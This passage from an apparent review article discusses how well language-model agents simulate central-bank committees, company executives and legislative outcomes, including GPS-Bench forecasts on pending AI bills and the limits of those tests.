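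Kazinnik and Sinclair also experiment with the simulation. They find that a president who publicly demands a different rate moves the committee about a tenth of the way toward that rate, while private pressure on its chair has no effect. They consider this consistent with Richard Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve before the 1972 election, but none of the 218 meetings tests the size of the effect. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for another simulated committee, but only on meetings in 2023 and 2024. With eight scheduled meetings a year, that is 15 out of 16.

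There is less evidence on simulated companies. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and predict how they had rated their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They compared its predictions with 6,075 real ratings from 2002 to 2025. Nobody had published the individual ratings, so the model can't have memorised them. Its predictions could still have drawn on data about how the economy later developed, but they showed no sign of this in the one quarter that Graham and colleagues checked, just before the pandemic.

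The model's average was 56.6, close to the executives' 60.1. Within a quarter, the simulated answers had about 75% of the spread of the human answers, but only 26% for executives who had no earlier answers to include in the prompt. Predictions of revenue growth matched less well. The study measures mood, not responses to a new rule, but its design would suit a policy test. A regulator could ask companies in confidence what they would do under a proposed AI law, have agents answer for the same companies, and compare the two sets of answers before anything became public.

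*Shachi* includes a small test of a real policy shock, the American tariffs of April 2025, using a language model released before they happened. In the most complete simulation, share prices moved in the same direction as those of comparable real companies. But the agents had also received a summary of research on how earlier tariffs had hurt markets, which made the direction easy to guess.

### Predictions that come due in January 2027

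GPS-Bench scores only the direction of an effect. A law that costs developers a little and one that drives them abroad both count as harm, although an official would treat them very differently. The benchmark also relies on public records, such as lobbying disclosures, company filings and lawsuits, which may not show that a developer quietly delayed a model or bargained with a regulator in private. Many of the test bills, which date from 2024 onwards, resemble older ones. Separate scores for measures without a close precedent would be more informative about the situation that worried Lucas.

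The team has also recorded 68 predictions about bills that were still pending. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of its bills that haven't become law by then will have failed. Those bills will supply the failures that the clean test lacked, but there may be too few successes. If the bills pass at the same rate as the earlier 14 out of 558, fewer than two of the 68 will become law, and a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right about 97% of the time.

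These predictions also concern what legislators do, not how companies respond once a law applies. GPS-Bench records the type and date of each predicted action, so researchers could register forecasts of which developers will comply with a new law, delay a release or go to court, and how many will do nothing.
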